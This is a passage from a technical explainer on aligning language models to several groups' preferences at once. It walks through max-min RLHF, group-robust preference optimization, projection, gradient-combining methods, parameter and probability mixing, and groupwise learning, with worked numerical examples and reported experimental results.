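min over groups m of Vₘ(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Developers start with the reference model, a set of prompts and one reward function per group. They then repeat three steps.

1. Generate responses with the current policy, score them with every group's reward function and average each group's scores.
2. Find the group with the lowest average.
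3. Update the policy once towards that group's reward, minus the KL penalty. The update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes better-than-expected responses more likely and limits how far the policy moves at once.

The output is the policy after the last update.

Suppose the reference model in the A-B-C example answers A 90% of the time and C 10%, and β is 0.1. Group 2's value starts at 0.1, so the first updates all use group 2's reward and make C more likely. When C passes 50%, group 1 has the lower value, and the updates start to switch between the groups. The KL penalty keeps pulling the policy back towards A, so if the steps are small, about 61% of the updates must use group 2's reward to keep the policy evenly split between A and C. Training on an equally weighted average of the two rewards would have left the policy at 90% A.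 The loop finds the weights that the egalitarian rule requires, so developers don't have to guess them.

Large steps can prevent the loop from settling. If each round trained the policy fully on the lowest group's reward, the policy would swing between choosing C almost every time and choosing A almost every time.

Like the egalitarian rule, the loop also depends on the units and zero points of the rewards. If group 2's reward were 1 lower for every response, the loop would train on that reward alone.

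A group that no policy can help causes a different failure. If its value is 0.2 whatever the model writes, and every other group's is higher, the loop selects it every time. Its reward provides no gradient, so only the KL penalty affects the policy, and the other groups gain nothing from training.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the loop by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. A simulated majority, which supplied 80% of the comparisons, preferred positive reviews, and a simulated minority preferred short ones. Training on a pooled reward produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while the loop produced reviews that were both positive and short. But short reviews can easily be positive, so in this test the loop could help one group without taking much from the other.

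### Training directly on comparisons

The loop needs a reward model for every group. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids reward models by using the exact solution for the trained policy in reverse. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must be

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore calculate the difference in reward from the policy's own probabilities, and train the policy to predict the comparisons. The loss for each comparison is

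−log σ(β · h), where h = log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))

Before training, h is 0 and every comparison has a loss of 0.69. At β = 0.1, a comparison's loss falls to 0.31 when training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 22,000.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, calculate the average loss separately on each group's comparisons and minimize the largest:

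L(π) = max over groups g of L_g(π)

They abbreviate the method to GRPO, which is also the name of an unrelated algorithm, group relative policy optimization.

The inputs are a reference model and comparisons with group labels. Every group starts with a weight, and training repeats three steps.

1. Draw a comparison at random and calculate its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of the group it came from by the exponential of that loss times a step size, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
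3. Update the policy on the comparison, in proportion to the group's new weight.

Steps 2 and 3 also give more weight to small groups' comparisons to make up for sampling them less often. The procedure outputs a single policy.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.5 and 0.9 and equal starting weights. With a step size of 1, one round of updates changes the weights to about 0.40 and 0.60. After ten rounds with the same losses, the weights would be about 0.02 and 0.98. In practice, the second group's loss should fall as its weight grows, which slows the shift.

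Ramesh and colleagues prove that the method converges when the loss is convex, which is the case when developers train only the model's last layer. The number of steps required for the guarantee is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the data, so a share of 1% requires ten times as many steps as a share of 10%.

The developers also put the group's name in each prompt, so the policy is group-conditioned and could answer A to group 1 and C to group 2. Ramesh and colleagues prove that if the policy can represent any set of answers, the worst-group version of the reward objective has the same solution as the ordinary one. The groups compete only when the model can't fit all of them equally well, perhaps because it is too small or has too little data. In that case, the method protects groups that are hard to learn, but it doesn't determine what a single answer for everyone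 should be.

### Mixing the average and the worst loss

Minimizing only the largest loss can make the average much worse. Ramesh and colleagues therefore offer a mixed version:

(1 − χ) · (weighted average of the groups' losses) + χ · (largest loss)

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.5 and 0.9 and shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and χ is 0.5. The weighted average loss is 0.58 and the largest loss is 0.9, so the result is halfway between them, at 0.74.

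This gives group 2 a total weight of 0.6, which is half of its 0.2 share plus the 0.5 that goes to the worst group. While group 2 remains the worst, lowering its loss by 0.1 improves the objective as long as group 1's loss rises by less than 0.15. Under the ordinary average, the limit would be 0.025. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how developers should choose χ.

### Testing the group-robust method

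The first tests used two artificial groups, with 300 comparisons among eight actions. Ramesh and colleagues compared the robust method with ordinary training and with a simpler correction that weights each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, the simpler correction did almost as well as the robust method. The robust method had a clearer advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues expect it to have no significant advantage when the groups are about equal in size and difficulty.

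A test with real opinions used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The model was Gemma-2B, which has about two billion parameters. Each prompt named a country and a survey question, and the model had to choose the most popular answer in that country over another answer picked at random. Training used identity preference optimization (IPO) instead of direct preference optimization (DPO). IPO aims for a fixed margin between the two answers and is less prone to pushing probabilities to extremes.

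Averaged over five runs, the robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO for the worst-served country, and a smaller gap between countries. Much of the extra weight went to two countries whose answers the model had predicted worst before preference training.

The surveys recorded people's opinions, not their judgments of chatbot responses. Each country counted as a single group with one preferred answer per question, so an answer that 40% of a country chose could produce the same training label as one that 95% chose. The test sets were also small, since a tenth of China's data is only about 31 questions.

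### Low loss and high welfare

A group's loss measures how well the policy predicts the group's comparisons, not how much the group values the policy's responses. In one variation of the artificial test, robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO on comparisons left out of training. But the worst-served group lost more reward under robust IPO's top-ranked action than under ordinary IPO's.

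Losses also depend on how consistently people choose. If a group picks A over C 73% of the time, even a perfect prediction of that probability has an average loss of 0.58. For a group that picks A 99% of the time, the minimum is 0.06. Suppose the first group is already at its minimum, while the second has a loss of 0.30 and could still improve. The method would put more and more weight on the first group, although the predictions for that group on this pair can't get any better. Developers could instead compare each group's loss with its minimum, but they would have to estimate that minimum.

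### Aiming at a target set

Xiong and Singh turn maximizing a welfare function into a geometric problem. Developers choose a welfare level c and define the target set as all value vectors with welfare of at least c. They then train toward the policy whose value vector, after subtracting the KL penalty, is closest to that set. This requires maximizing a series of weighted sums, which is much easier than maximizing most welfare functions.

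1. Choose some starting weights and find the best policy for that weighted sum.
2. Measure the policy's value vector and average it with those from earlier rounds.
3. Find the point in the target set nearest to this average. The direction from the average to that point gives the weights for the next round.

In the theoretical version, the output is a mixture that uses each round's policy equally often.

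The A-B-C example takes two rounds if there is no KL penalty. Suppose the target is at least 0.5 for each group and the starting weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The best policy is "always A", with values (1, 0). The nearest point in the target set is (1, 0.5), so the next round puts all the weight on group 2. The best policy is then "always C", with values (0, 1). The average of the two policies' values is (0.5, 0.5), which is in the target set, so the final policy answers A half the time and C the other half.

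The choice of c can change the result. Suppose one policy gives two groups values of 0.9 and 0.4, and another gives both groups 0.5. Only the second policy meets a target of at least 0.5 for each group. If the target is at least 1 for each group, the first policy is closer, at a distance of 0.61 compared with 0.71, even though it gives the worse-off group less. If the target is too low, the search can stop at a policy that leaves room to improve everyone's value. For the egalitarian rule with two rewards, Xiong and Singh prove that setting c too high or too low by 0.1 reduces the lowest value by at most about 0.24.

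### Targets for several groups

Xiong and Singh let each group set its own requirement for a shared set of attribute rewards. The scores that meet a group's requirement form its target set. Their "consensus" goal is to bring the policy's scores as close as possible to the region where all the target sets overlap. The sets always overlap, because high enough scores satisfy everyone, but there may be no policy that reaches the overlap. If one group requires a harmlessness score of 1, another requires a humour score of 1.2, and a policy scores 0.7 on harmlessness and 1.0 on humour, its distance from the overlap is about 0.36.

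The "aggregation" goal measures the distance to each group's target set separately, squares the distances and combines them using a power mean with exponent q. In the same example, the shortfalls are 0.3 and 0.2, which gives 0.065 with equal weights and q = 1. Developers can give some groups more weight, or raise q to give more influence to the group furthest from its target set. A higher q weakens the guarantee on how fast the method converges. Halving the error bound takes four times as many rounds at q = 1 and sixteen times as many at q = 2.

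Developers can also use a group's feedback to estimate the weight it gives each attribute. Members compare two responses, name the attribute that differs most between them, and say which response is better on that attribute. If members often name humour even when the difference in humour is small, the estimated weight on humour is high.

### Testing projection optimization

Xiong and Singh trained a separate version of LLaMA2-7B on each of three public reward models, which scored harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They then combined these versions to get the policy for each weighted sum of the rewards, without further training. Their practical method averages the weights from successive rounds instead of the value vectors. They ran it for seven rounds and used 100 samples to estimate each value vector.

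With one group and an exponent of 1/2, projection came closer to the target than the other methods in nine of ten settings, though some margins were tiny. One of the other methods trained directly on the power mean, which isn't defined for negative rewards, so the researchers replaced negative scores with 0. A response scoring −3 was then treated the same as one scoring −1, which may explain why that method usually did badly. Projection avoids this problem because the distance from a negative value vector to the target set is still defined.

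The table below covers two simulated groups and the consensus goal. The first group required a power mean of at least 1.3, and the second required at least 1 for both harmlessness and humour. The comparison method trained on the lowest of three scores for each response, while the max-min loop compares averages over the whole policy. Lower distances are better.

| Weights on harmlessness and humour | Distance with projection | Distance with max-min variant |
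|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.58 | 1.17 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.62 | 1.34 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Projection was closer in three of the five settings and varied less. It was also closer in four of five settings with harmlessness and helpfulness, but those results provide little evidence about how the method handles several groups. The second group only required that neither score be negative, a condition the first group's target already included, so the second group changed nothing.

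In a separate test of the egalitarian rule with one group, neither max-min training nor projection did better on both pairs of rewards. Max-min training had the higher minimum for harmlessness and humour, 1.146 compared with 1.097. Projection had the higher minimum for harmlessness and helpfulness, 0.034 compared with −0.135.

### Combining gradients

Another family of methods adjusts each training step. For each group, developers calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the group's value. They then look for a combined step that increases every group's value.

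Suppose a model has only two parameters and the two groups' gradients are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). A small step changes each group's value by the step's dot product with that group's gradient. A step along the plain average, (−0.5, 0.5), changes group 1's value by −0.5 and group 2's by +1.5 per unit of step size. A step along 0.7g₁ + 0.3g₂, which is (0.1, 0.3), raises both values by 0.1 per unit.

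These weights come from the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. If the shortest combination isn't zero, a small enough step along it helps every group. If it is zero, the algorithm stops because the policy is Pareto-stationary, meaning that no direction improves every group's value at a positive rate.

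A Pareto-stationary policy isn't always Pareto-optimal, because a larger change might still help everybody. Even when it is, its balance between the groups may be arbitrary. In the A-B-C example, every mixture of A and C is stationary, since making A more likely helps group 1 exactly as much as it hurts group 2. Without a KL penalty, a model that starts at 90% A therefore stays there, as does one that starts at 40%.

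The starting point affects the outcome even when both groups can gain. If every step helps both groups equally, the group that starts ahead keeps its lead, as it did under Nash bargaining. Developers who want a different balance still have to choose a welfare function.

### A cheaper combination

MGDA needs a separate gradient for each reward. For a model with seven billion parameters, ten gradients at two bytes per number take up 140 gigabytes. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, which avoids this by comparing advantages instead of gradients. An advantage is a single number showing how much better or worse a response scored than expected.

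PAMA first replaces negative advantages with 0. It then chooses the weights that bring the combined advantage as close to 0 as possible. He and Maghsudi derive a simple formula for these weights. If the advantages for two rewards are 0.5 and 0.2, the combined advantage is 0.2, the smaller of the two. If they are 0.5 and −0.4, it is 0.

He and Maghsudi estimate that calculating the weights for combining ten rewards in a model with ten billion parameters takes about 10¹² operations with MGDA and 10 with PAMA. A modern graphics processor can do 10¹² operations in about a second or less, so most of PAMA's practical saving probably comes from not having to calculate and store a gradient for each reward, which the estimate leaves out.

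The simplification also discards information. Suppose the model is equally likely to give three responses, with the following advantages.

| Response | Advantage for group 1 | Advantage for group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −0.1 |
| Second | −0.1 | 1 |
| Third | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Replacing the third response with an even mixture of the first two would help both groups. But if developers apply PAMA's formula to each response separately, all three combined advantages are 0 and the policy doesn't change. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point under certain assumptions, but setting negative advantages to 0 changes the objective.

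The PAMA experiments used models with 125 million to seven billion parameters and a single graphics card. In eight runs with GPT-2, PAMA achieved higher rewards for both positive sentiment and length than a fixed weighted sum or an approximate version of MGDA. The larger set of experiments also used rewards for harmlessness and humour. These rewards all measure attributes of the text, so the experiments don't show how PAMA would divide gains between groups of people.

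### Allowing one reward to fall

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that methods like MGDA stop too early, because a policy can sometimes reach a better outcome for every objective only by first doing worse on one of them. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), allows such losses when the other objectives gain enough.

For each word or part of a word the model generates, PLC calculates an advantage for every reward. If one advantage is negative and the weighted total of the others is positive, PLC shrinks the negative one toward zero. The larger that total, the more PLC shrinks the negative advantage.

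Suppose an output has advantages of +2 and −2.4 under two equally weighted rewards. Their ordinary average is −0.2, so training would make the output less likely. PLC shrinks losses, and its temperature setting controls how quickly they shrink. At a temperature of 1, the −2.4 counts as only about −0.57, so the average becomes +0.71 and training makes the output more likely.

This may be a reasonable way to explore when the rewards measure helpfulness and harmlessness. If they belonged to two groups of people, PLC would discount one group's loss because the other group gained, even though the loss was larger than the gain. Tan and colleagues intend this discount to fade during training, and they assume it does in their proof of convergence.

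However, a temporary loss is hard to tell from a real conflict. Tan and colleagues define a trap as a stationary policy from which the other objectives could still gain a lot if one objective lost. An even mixture of A and C meets this definition, although no policy in the example is better for both groups.

PLC can also change the starting balance. Suppose the model answers A 90% of the time and C 10%. Another A gives group 1 an advantage of 0.1, because group 1 already expects A, while a C gives group 2 an advantage of 0.9. PLC discounts group 1's loss from C more than group 2's loss from A, so training moves the model towards an even split between A and C. Developers never state this result as a welfare function. It comes from the formula for discounting losses.

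Tan and colleagues compared PLC with several methods on Llama-3.1-8B, including GAPO (gradient-adaptive policy optimization), which applies multiple gradient descent to language models. They gave helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the responses. The last column shows the average score from the reward models.

| Method | Judge: helpfulness | Judge: harmlessness | Judge: average | Reward models: average |
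|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 | 0.89 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 | 0.75 |
| Rewards described in the prompt | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 | 0.66 |
| Averaged model weights | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 | 0.29 |

PLC had the best averages, and the judge's results were similar for a smaller model. But the judge gave one model trained on a single reward an average of 7.13, higher than GAPO's, so handling both rewards during training didn't always help. PLC's developers, like PAMA's, tested their method only on attribute rewards in these experiments, and GAPO's scores here have the same limitation.

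### Being cautious when data are thin

All these methods can exploit errors in the estimated rewards. If few members of a group have judged a response, its estimated reward may be too high by chance, and training will then make that response common. Pessimistic optimization reduces this risk by lowering uncertain reward estimates. Zhong and colleagues do this by choosing the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable rewards in the confidence sets.

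Suppose response B has an estimated reward of 0.5 for each of two groups, with a margin of error of 0.05. A new response, E, has an estimated reward of 0.6 for each group. Its margin is 0.05 for group 1 but 0.3 for group 2, which has judged few responses like it. On the estimates alone, E has the higher Nash score, 0.6 to 0.5. The pessimistic rule instead uses the lowest plausible rewards, which are 0.55 and 0.3 for E. These give E a Nash score of 0.41, so B ranks higher under this rule with 0.45.

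Pessimism can also change the balance between groups. Suppose uncertainty lowers every policy's value by 0.05 for group 1 and by 0.25 for group 2. The egalitarian rule would then choose the mixture of A and C that equalizes p − 0.05 and 0.75 − p, which gives p = 0.4. Group 2 gets 0.6 and group 1 gets 0.4 only because developers know less about group 2. This advantage disappears as group 2 supplies more comparisons.

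Xiong and Singh take a related approach in the theoretical version of projection optimization. When training on a fixed dataset, they look for reward functions that fit the comparisons well but make the best achievable weighted sum low. When they can collect new comparisons during training, they look for reward functions that still fit the comparisons but make that sum high, so that the policy tries responses whose rewards are uncertain and people can judge them. Their experiments used existing reward models and didn't test either method.

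### Computing costs

The main costs are storing reward models, calculating gradients and training again when the balance changes.

| Method | What developers need first | Main work in each round | After a change of balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min loop | A reward model for each group | Score responses for every group and calculate one gradient | Train again |
| Group-robust optimization | Comparisons with group labels | Calculate one gradient and adjust the group weights | Train again |
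| Projection, practical version | A reward model and a trained policy for each reward | Generate and score a sample of responses | Search for new weights |
| MGDA | A reward model for each reward | Calculate and combine a gradient for each reward | Offers no direct control over the balance |
| PAMA | A reward model for each reward | Score responses and calculate one gradient | Offers no direct control over the balance |
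| PLC | A reward model for each reward | Score responses, adjust the advantages and calculate one gradient | Train again |

Group-robust optimization is the simplest to run. Each of Ramesh and colleagues' training runs took three to five hours on one graphics processor, though with a small model and only a few thousand survey questions. The max-min loop takes more compute because it scores every response once for each group. If the groups share most of a reward model, as in Zhong and colleagues' method, one pass through the shared part can provide all the scores.

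Projection requires the most initial training, since developers must train a policy for every reward. They must also run all those policies to generate each response. But Xiong and Singh could then try a new target with seven rounds of 100 samples, without training the model again.

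## Keeping several balances available

Developers who keep a separate trained policy for each reward, as Xiong and Singh did, can also let a user or operator choose the weights later. Most methods for doing this date from 2023 and 2024. Their developers tested them on attribute rewards, mostly with language models of about seven billion parameters, so the original results are mainly of historical interest.

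### Multiplying the models' probabilities

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, raise each model's probability for a response to the power of that model's weight and multiply the results:

π(y) is proportional to π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. One model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the first response scores √(0.9 · 0.2), or about 0.424, and the second scores √(0.1 · 0.8), or about 0.283. Dividing both scores by their sum gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

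The rule follows from the exact solution for a trained policy. If π₁ is proportional to π₀ · exp(R₁/β) and π₂ to π₀ · exp(R₂/β), their weighted product is proportional to π₀ · exp((w₁R₁ + w₂R₂)/β), which is the policy that training on the weighted average of the rewards would have produced. The result is exact if both models started from the same reference model, were trained with the same penalty strength β, and reached the optimum for their own reward.

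Averaging the probabilities would have given 0.55 and 0.45, the same as tossing a coin to choose between the two models. The two methods differ more when a good compromise exists. Suppose that B is worth 0.9 to each group in the A-B-C example, β = 0.1, and the reference model gives all three responses equal probability. Group 1's policy then answers A about 73% of the time and B about 27%, while group 2's answers C about 73% of the time and B about 27%. A coin toss between the two policies therefore produces B about 27% of the time. Multiplying their probabilities produces B about 96% of the time, because each policy gives the other group's favourite almost no probability.

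The compromise, B, remains available only because the KL penalty leaves it some probability. Without a penalty, group 1's policy would always answer A and group 2's would always answer C, so nobody could tell from those policies whether B was an excellent compromise or a terrible one. Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this for every method that combines policies without access to the rewards they were trained on.

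The rule is also exact only when applied to whole responses, and there are far too many of those to list. In practice, Shi and colleagues apply it to one word or part of a word at a time and always pick the highest-scoring option. Sampling each word instead would still not match the exact policy. Suppose two models each start their responses with X or Y equally often. After X, one model picks the first of two continuations 90% of the time, and the other picks it 10% of the time. After Y, the models agree on the rest. The exact policy starts with X 37.5% of the time, because each continuation of X suits only one group. The word-by-word version starts with X half the time, because the models don't disagree until the next word.

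Errors in the separate models also carry over. Shi and colleagues' upper bound on the resulting loss is proportional to the largest error in any log probability and grows exponentially with the models' distance from the reference model.

The method runs every model for every response. The models can differ in size, but they must divide text into the same units. In the 2024 experiments, with three objectives weighted equally, the method achieved 12.8% more reward than averaging the models' parameters. Training directly on the weighted rewards, which takes more computation, still gave a better balance between harmlessness and humour.

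### Averaging the models' parameters

Running several models at once takes a lot of computing power. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) avoid this by training one copy of a model for each reward and averaging the copies' parameters, using the weights chosen for the rewards. The result is a single model of the usual size, and anyone who wants a different balance can recalculate the average without further training.

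Neural networks are not linear, so the average of two need not behave like a compromise between them. Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses. The first is that the averaged model scores at least as high on every reward as the weighted average of the separate models' scores. The second is that the averaged models are Pareto-optimal among the models that the same training procedure could have produced.

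The first hypothesis is a weak claim, since choosing at random between the separate models would satisfy it exactly. Averaging parameters is only interesting if it does better than random choice, and in the published tests it generally did. In two summarization tests with LLaMA-7B, the averaged models came close to models trained separately for each weighting. Each set of models was scored on how far it fell short of an ideal point, so lower is better. The averaged models scored 0.367 in one test and 1.176 in the other, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for the separately trained models. Rame and colleagues prove that their approach is nearly optimal, but only for a simplified case where rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters.

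Shi and colleagues prove that there is no such guarantee in general. They point out that a language model's attention layers multiply pairs of matrices together. Reversing the sign of both matrices in a pair leaves the product, and therefore the model's behaviour, unchanged, but averaging the original matrices with the reversed ones gives zero, which ruins the layer. Copies of one model are unlikely to drift this far apart in ordinary training, but the example shows why they need to start from the same parameters and stay close to them. In the special case where training changes only a final linear layer, averaging parameters is equivalent to multiplying probabilities word by word.

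*Personalized Soups* (2023) uses parameter averaging to serve people whose preferences conflict. Its main attraction is that the number of models to train grows linearly with the number of preferences. Ten either-or choices of style have 1,024 combinations, but developers would need to train only 20 models, one for each option.

### Training for particular weights

Developers who know roughly which balances they will need can train a model for each. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to do this without reinforcement learning. The method, multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), extends DPO to several rewards.

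For two groups, developers first fit an ordinary reward model to group 2's comparisons. They then train the policy on group 1's comparisons. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences in the two groups' rewards between the chosen and rejected responses, and let h be the same log ratio as in DPO. If the policy is optimal for w · R₁ + (1 − w) · R₂, then β · h must equal w · d₁ + (1 − w) · d₂. Rearranging gives

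d₁ = (β · h − (1 − w) · d₂) / w

The loss for each comparison is −log σ(d₁), so the policy learns to predict group 1's choices after adjusting for group 2's preferences. Suppose group 1 prefers one response by 1 and group 2 prefers the other by 1. At w = 0.5, the best value of h is 0, so the policy keeps the reference model's odds between the two. At w = 0.8, the best value of β · h is 0.6. With β = 0.1, the policy's odds in favour of group 1's choice are then about 400 times the reference model's.

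In theory, MODPO reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted rewards. That assumes the Bradley-Terry model holds, group 2's reward model is accurate, and the policy has enough data and flexibility to reach its own optimum. Zhou and colleagues reported that MODPO used a third as much compute as reinforcement learning. Each new weighting still requires another training run.

One model can also cover all the weightings if the desired balance is part of its prompt. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) train such a model in *Rewards-in-Context* with supervised fine-tuning alone, using about 10% of the processor time of a reinforcement-learning baseline. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* that each training example in this method includes the response's reward scores, so the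 model learns which kinds of response go with which scores. When someone uses the model, the system converts their weights into target scores and adds those scores to the prompt.

With two rewards, any weight of at least 0.5 sets the target to the highest score seen, and smaller weights scale the target down towards the lowest. On a scale from 0 to 1, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become targets of 1 and 0.4, while equal weights make both targets 1. No response in the original A-B-C example scores 1 for both groups, so the model would have to extrapolate from its training examples and might not produce a good compromise.

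The four methods trade cost against exactness in different ways.

| Method | Models to train | Models to run for each response | When it is optimal for a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying probabilities | One per reward | One per reward | For whole responses, if each model is optimal for its own reward |
| Averaging parameters | One per reward | One | Only in special cases |
| MODPO | One per weighting | One | If the other reward models are accurate and training reaches its optimum |
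| Rewards-in-Context | One | One | No general guarantee |

All four methods need someone to supply the weights, and Mukherjee and colleagues argue that people's preferences are often hard to express as weights. Their method trains a few policies, five by default, that differ as much as possible, and people choose among them. On a graph of two objectives, each policy covers the rectangle between its scores and zero, and training maximizes the total area covered. Policies with similar scores add little area because their rectangles overlap.

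This principle, applied to the groups' values on the line between A and C, would place two policies at (1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3), so neither group would be offered its ideal policy. Developers who offer a short list of balances partly decide the balance themselves, even if users make the final choice.

### Which balances are worth offering

A choice between two objectives is useful only if they conflict. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (September 2026), Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether developers can predict such conflicts before training. They paired helpfulness with seven other qualities, using human ratings for four pairs and GPT-4's ratings for three. For one quality, length, they trained models towards both longer and shorter answers.

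They took two measurements for each pair of qualities. The first, the conflict rate, is the share of response pairs on which the two qualities favour different responses. The second is the correlation between the two qualities' scores on the reference model's answers to a set of prompts. They then trained MODPO models at five or six weights and checked on 400 new prompts whether both scores had improved over the reference model's.

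| Paired with helpfulness | Ratings from | Correlation | Conflict rate | Both scores improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 0.98 | 3% | At every weight |
| Coherence | People | 0.91 | 7% | At every weight |
| Complexity | People | 0.10 | 20% | At two of five weights |
| Longer answers | People | −0.16 | 23% | At one weight |
| Shorter answers | People | 0.16 | 77% | At no weight |
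| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18% | At no weight |
| Following instructions | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16% | At no weight |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19% | At no weight |

With human ratings, the measurements predicted the results fairly well. A single model could improve both helpfulness and correctness, so users didn't need to choose between them, but there was a trade-off between helpfulness and brevity.

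The predictions failed for the pairs that GPT-4 had rated. Models trained on those ratings repeated themselves and wrote very long answers, averaging around 970 words in some cases. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with controls on repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 for these pairs and barely changed for the others. Some of the apparent conflict therefore came from how the models generated text. The same reward model scored both sets of answers, though, so it's unclear from this study whether the answers improved or the reward model simply penalizes repetition.

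A second experiment measured how well a few trained models can approximate the balances between them. The researchers trained models at six evenly spaced weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, then compared two shortcuts with training a new model at an intermediate weight. The nearest existing model's scores differed from the new model's by an average of 1.06 points for helpfulness and 2.32 for harmlessness. Averaging the parameters of the two neighbouring models gave differences of 1.11 and 1.18. With only three trained models, the nearest one differed by 2.01 and 2.79. Averaging was closer overall, but its helpfulness error was large near one end of the range.

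These results come from training each model once and balancing only two qualities at a time, and they were scored with reward models. None of the pairs involved two groups of people. Developers could calculate a conflict rate for two groups that had judged the same responses, but random variation in people's choices would inflate it. If two groups had identical rewards and each picked the better response 73% of the time, single comparisons from the two groups would still conflict 39% of the time.

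### Giving each group its own answers

A group-conditioned policy sometimes makes a balance unnecessary. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user, who value two responses the way groups 1 and 2 value A and C. Every fixed policy has an average welfare of 1/2, but giving each type its favourite response raises the average to 1.

If the groups don't overlap, developers can train a separate policy for each. But a retired nurse with grandchildren belongs to several groups and still receives one answer. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group would remove the overlap, but K groups can form up to 2^K combinations, so ten groups can form 1,024. Even if 100,000 users were spread evenly across them, each combination would have fewer than 100 people, and in reality many would have almost none.

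Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm from October 2026, keeps one set of response probabilities, called a lottery, for each named group instead of one for each combination. Every lottery starts equal to the reference model, and every group starts with the same weight. Each new user then provides one comparison.

1. Mix the lotteries of all the groups the user belongs to, in proportion to the groups' current weights and learning rates.
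2. Draw one response from this mixture and another at random from the remaining responses, and ask the user to choose.
3. In each of the user's groups, shift the lottery towards the winner and away from the loser, without moving too far from the reference model.
4. Raise a group's weight if its lottery had favoured the winner over the loser more strongly than the mixture did, and lower the weight if it had favoured the winner less.

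Suppose a user belongs to two groups. The first has weight 0.3, and its lottery gives response A a probability of 0.8. The second has weight 0.1, and its lottery gives A a probability of 0.2. With equal learning rates, the mixture gives A a probability of 0.65. The finished policy averages the mixtures from every round. The system can do this by picking a saved round at random and using that round's lotteries.

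One comparison updates several lotteries, so there is no need to collect separate data for every combination. The number of comparisons the guarantee requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to a group's share of the population. With six possible responses, choosing pairs as in step 2 instead of at random reduces one factor in that number from 15 to 5.

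The guarantee covers the average for each named group. It doesn't separately cover combinations of groups, so older experts could do badly even when the averages for older people and for experts are both fine. Developers can add older experts to the list as a separate group, which is easy unless there are very few of them.

### The coffee test

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on a survey in which people tasted and rated four coffees. The analysis covered 3,369 people in six overlapping groups: everyone together, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The algorithm received one simulated comparison per person, derived from that person's ratings. The researchers then used the ratings of people left out of training to calculate each group's distortion relative to its own best fixed lottery. The figures below are the highest group distortion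 in each run, averaged across runs, and lower is better.

| Method | Worst group's distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 |
| Coffees served at random, without training | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 |

A distortion of 1.08 means the worst-off group got about 93% of its benchmark, compared with about 78% at 1.28. Both methods that trained one policy for everybody raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups, so serving coffees at random did better on this measure. GLHF's lead over random serving was much smaller than its lead over the other trained policies. The limit on divergence from the reference model prevented every policy, including the benchmarks, from serving any one coffee more than about 73% of the time.

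The main version of the test assumed that people always chose the coffee they had rated higher. Worst-case distortion has no upper bound under that assumption, so the theory doesn't explain the good result. With moderately noisy choices, GLHF scored 1.09 and Nash learning 1.27. With very noisy choices, a version of GLHF that drew its pairs at random did slightly worse than serving coffees at random.

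The test used one prompt with four fixed responses. A chatbot has to compose responses to new prompts, and GLHF has no mechanism yet for applying what it learns about one prompt to another. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and they included some groups whose tastes differed from the average. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. GLHF scored 1.07 and Nash learning 1.36, but no real people rated the answers.

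### Private answers and shared decisions

Coffee is an easy case because people don't mind what others drink. Separate answers can't help when a single decision binds everyone. Even if a reservoir's control system accurately models what the farmers and the people on the shore each want, the reservoir has only one water level, so somebody has to choose a collective policy.

Vamplew and colleagues distinguish between adjusting a system to its current user and choosing a policy that reflects the interests of all stakeholders. A set of ready-made policies helps in both cases. The user can simply pick one, but stakeholders choosing together need a consultation, a vote or a welfare function.

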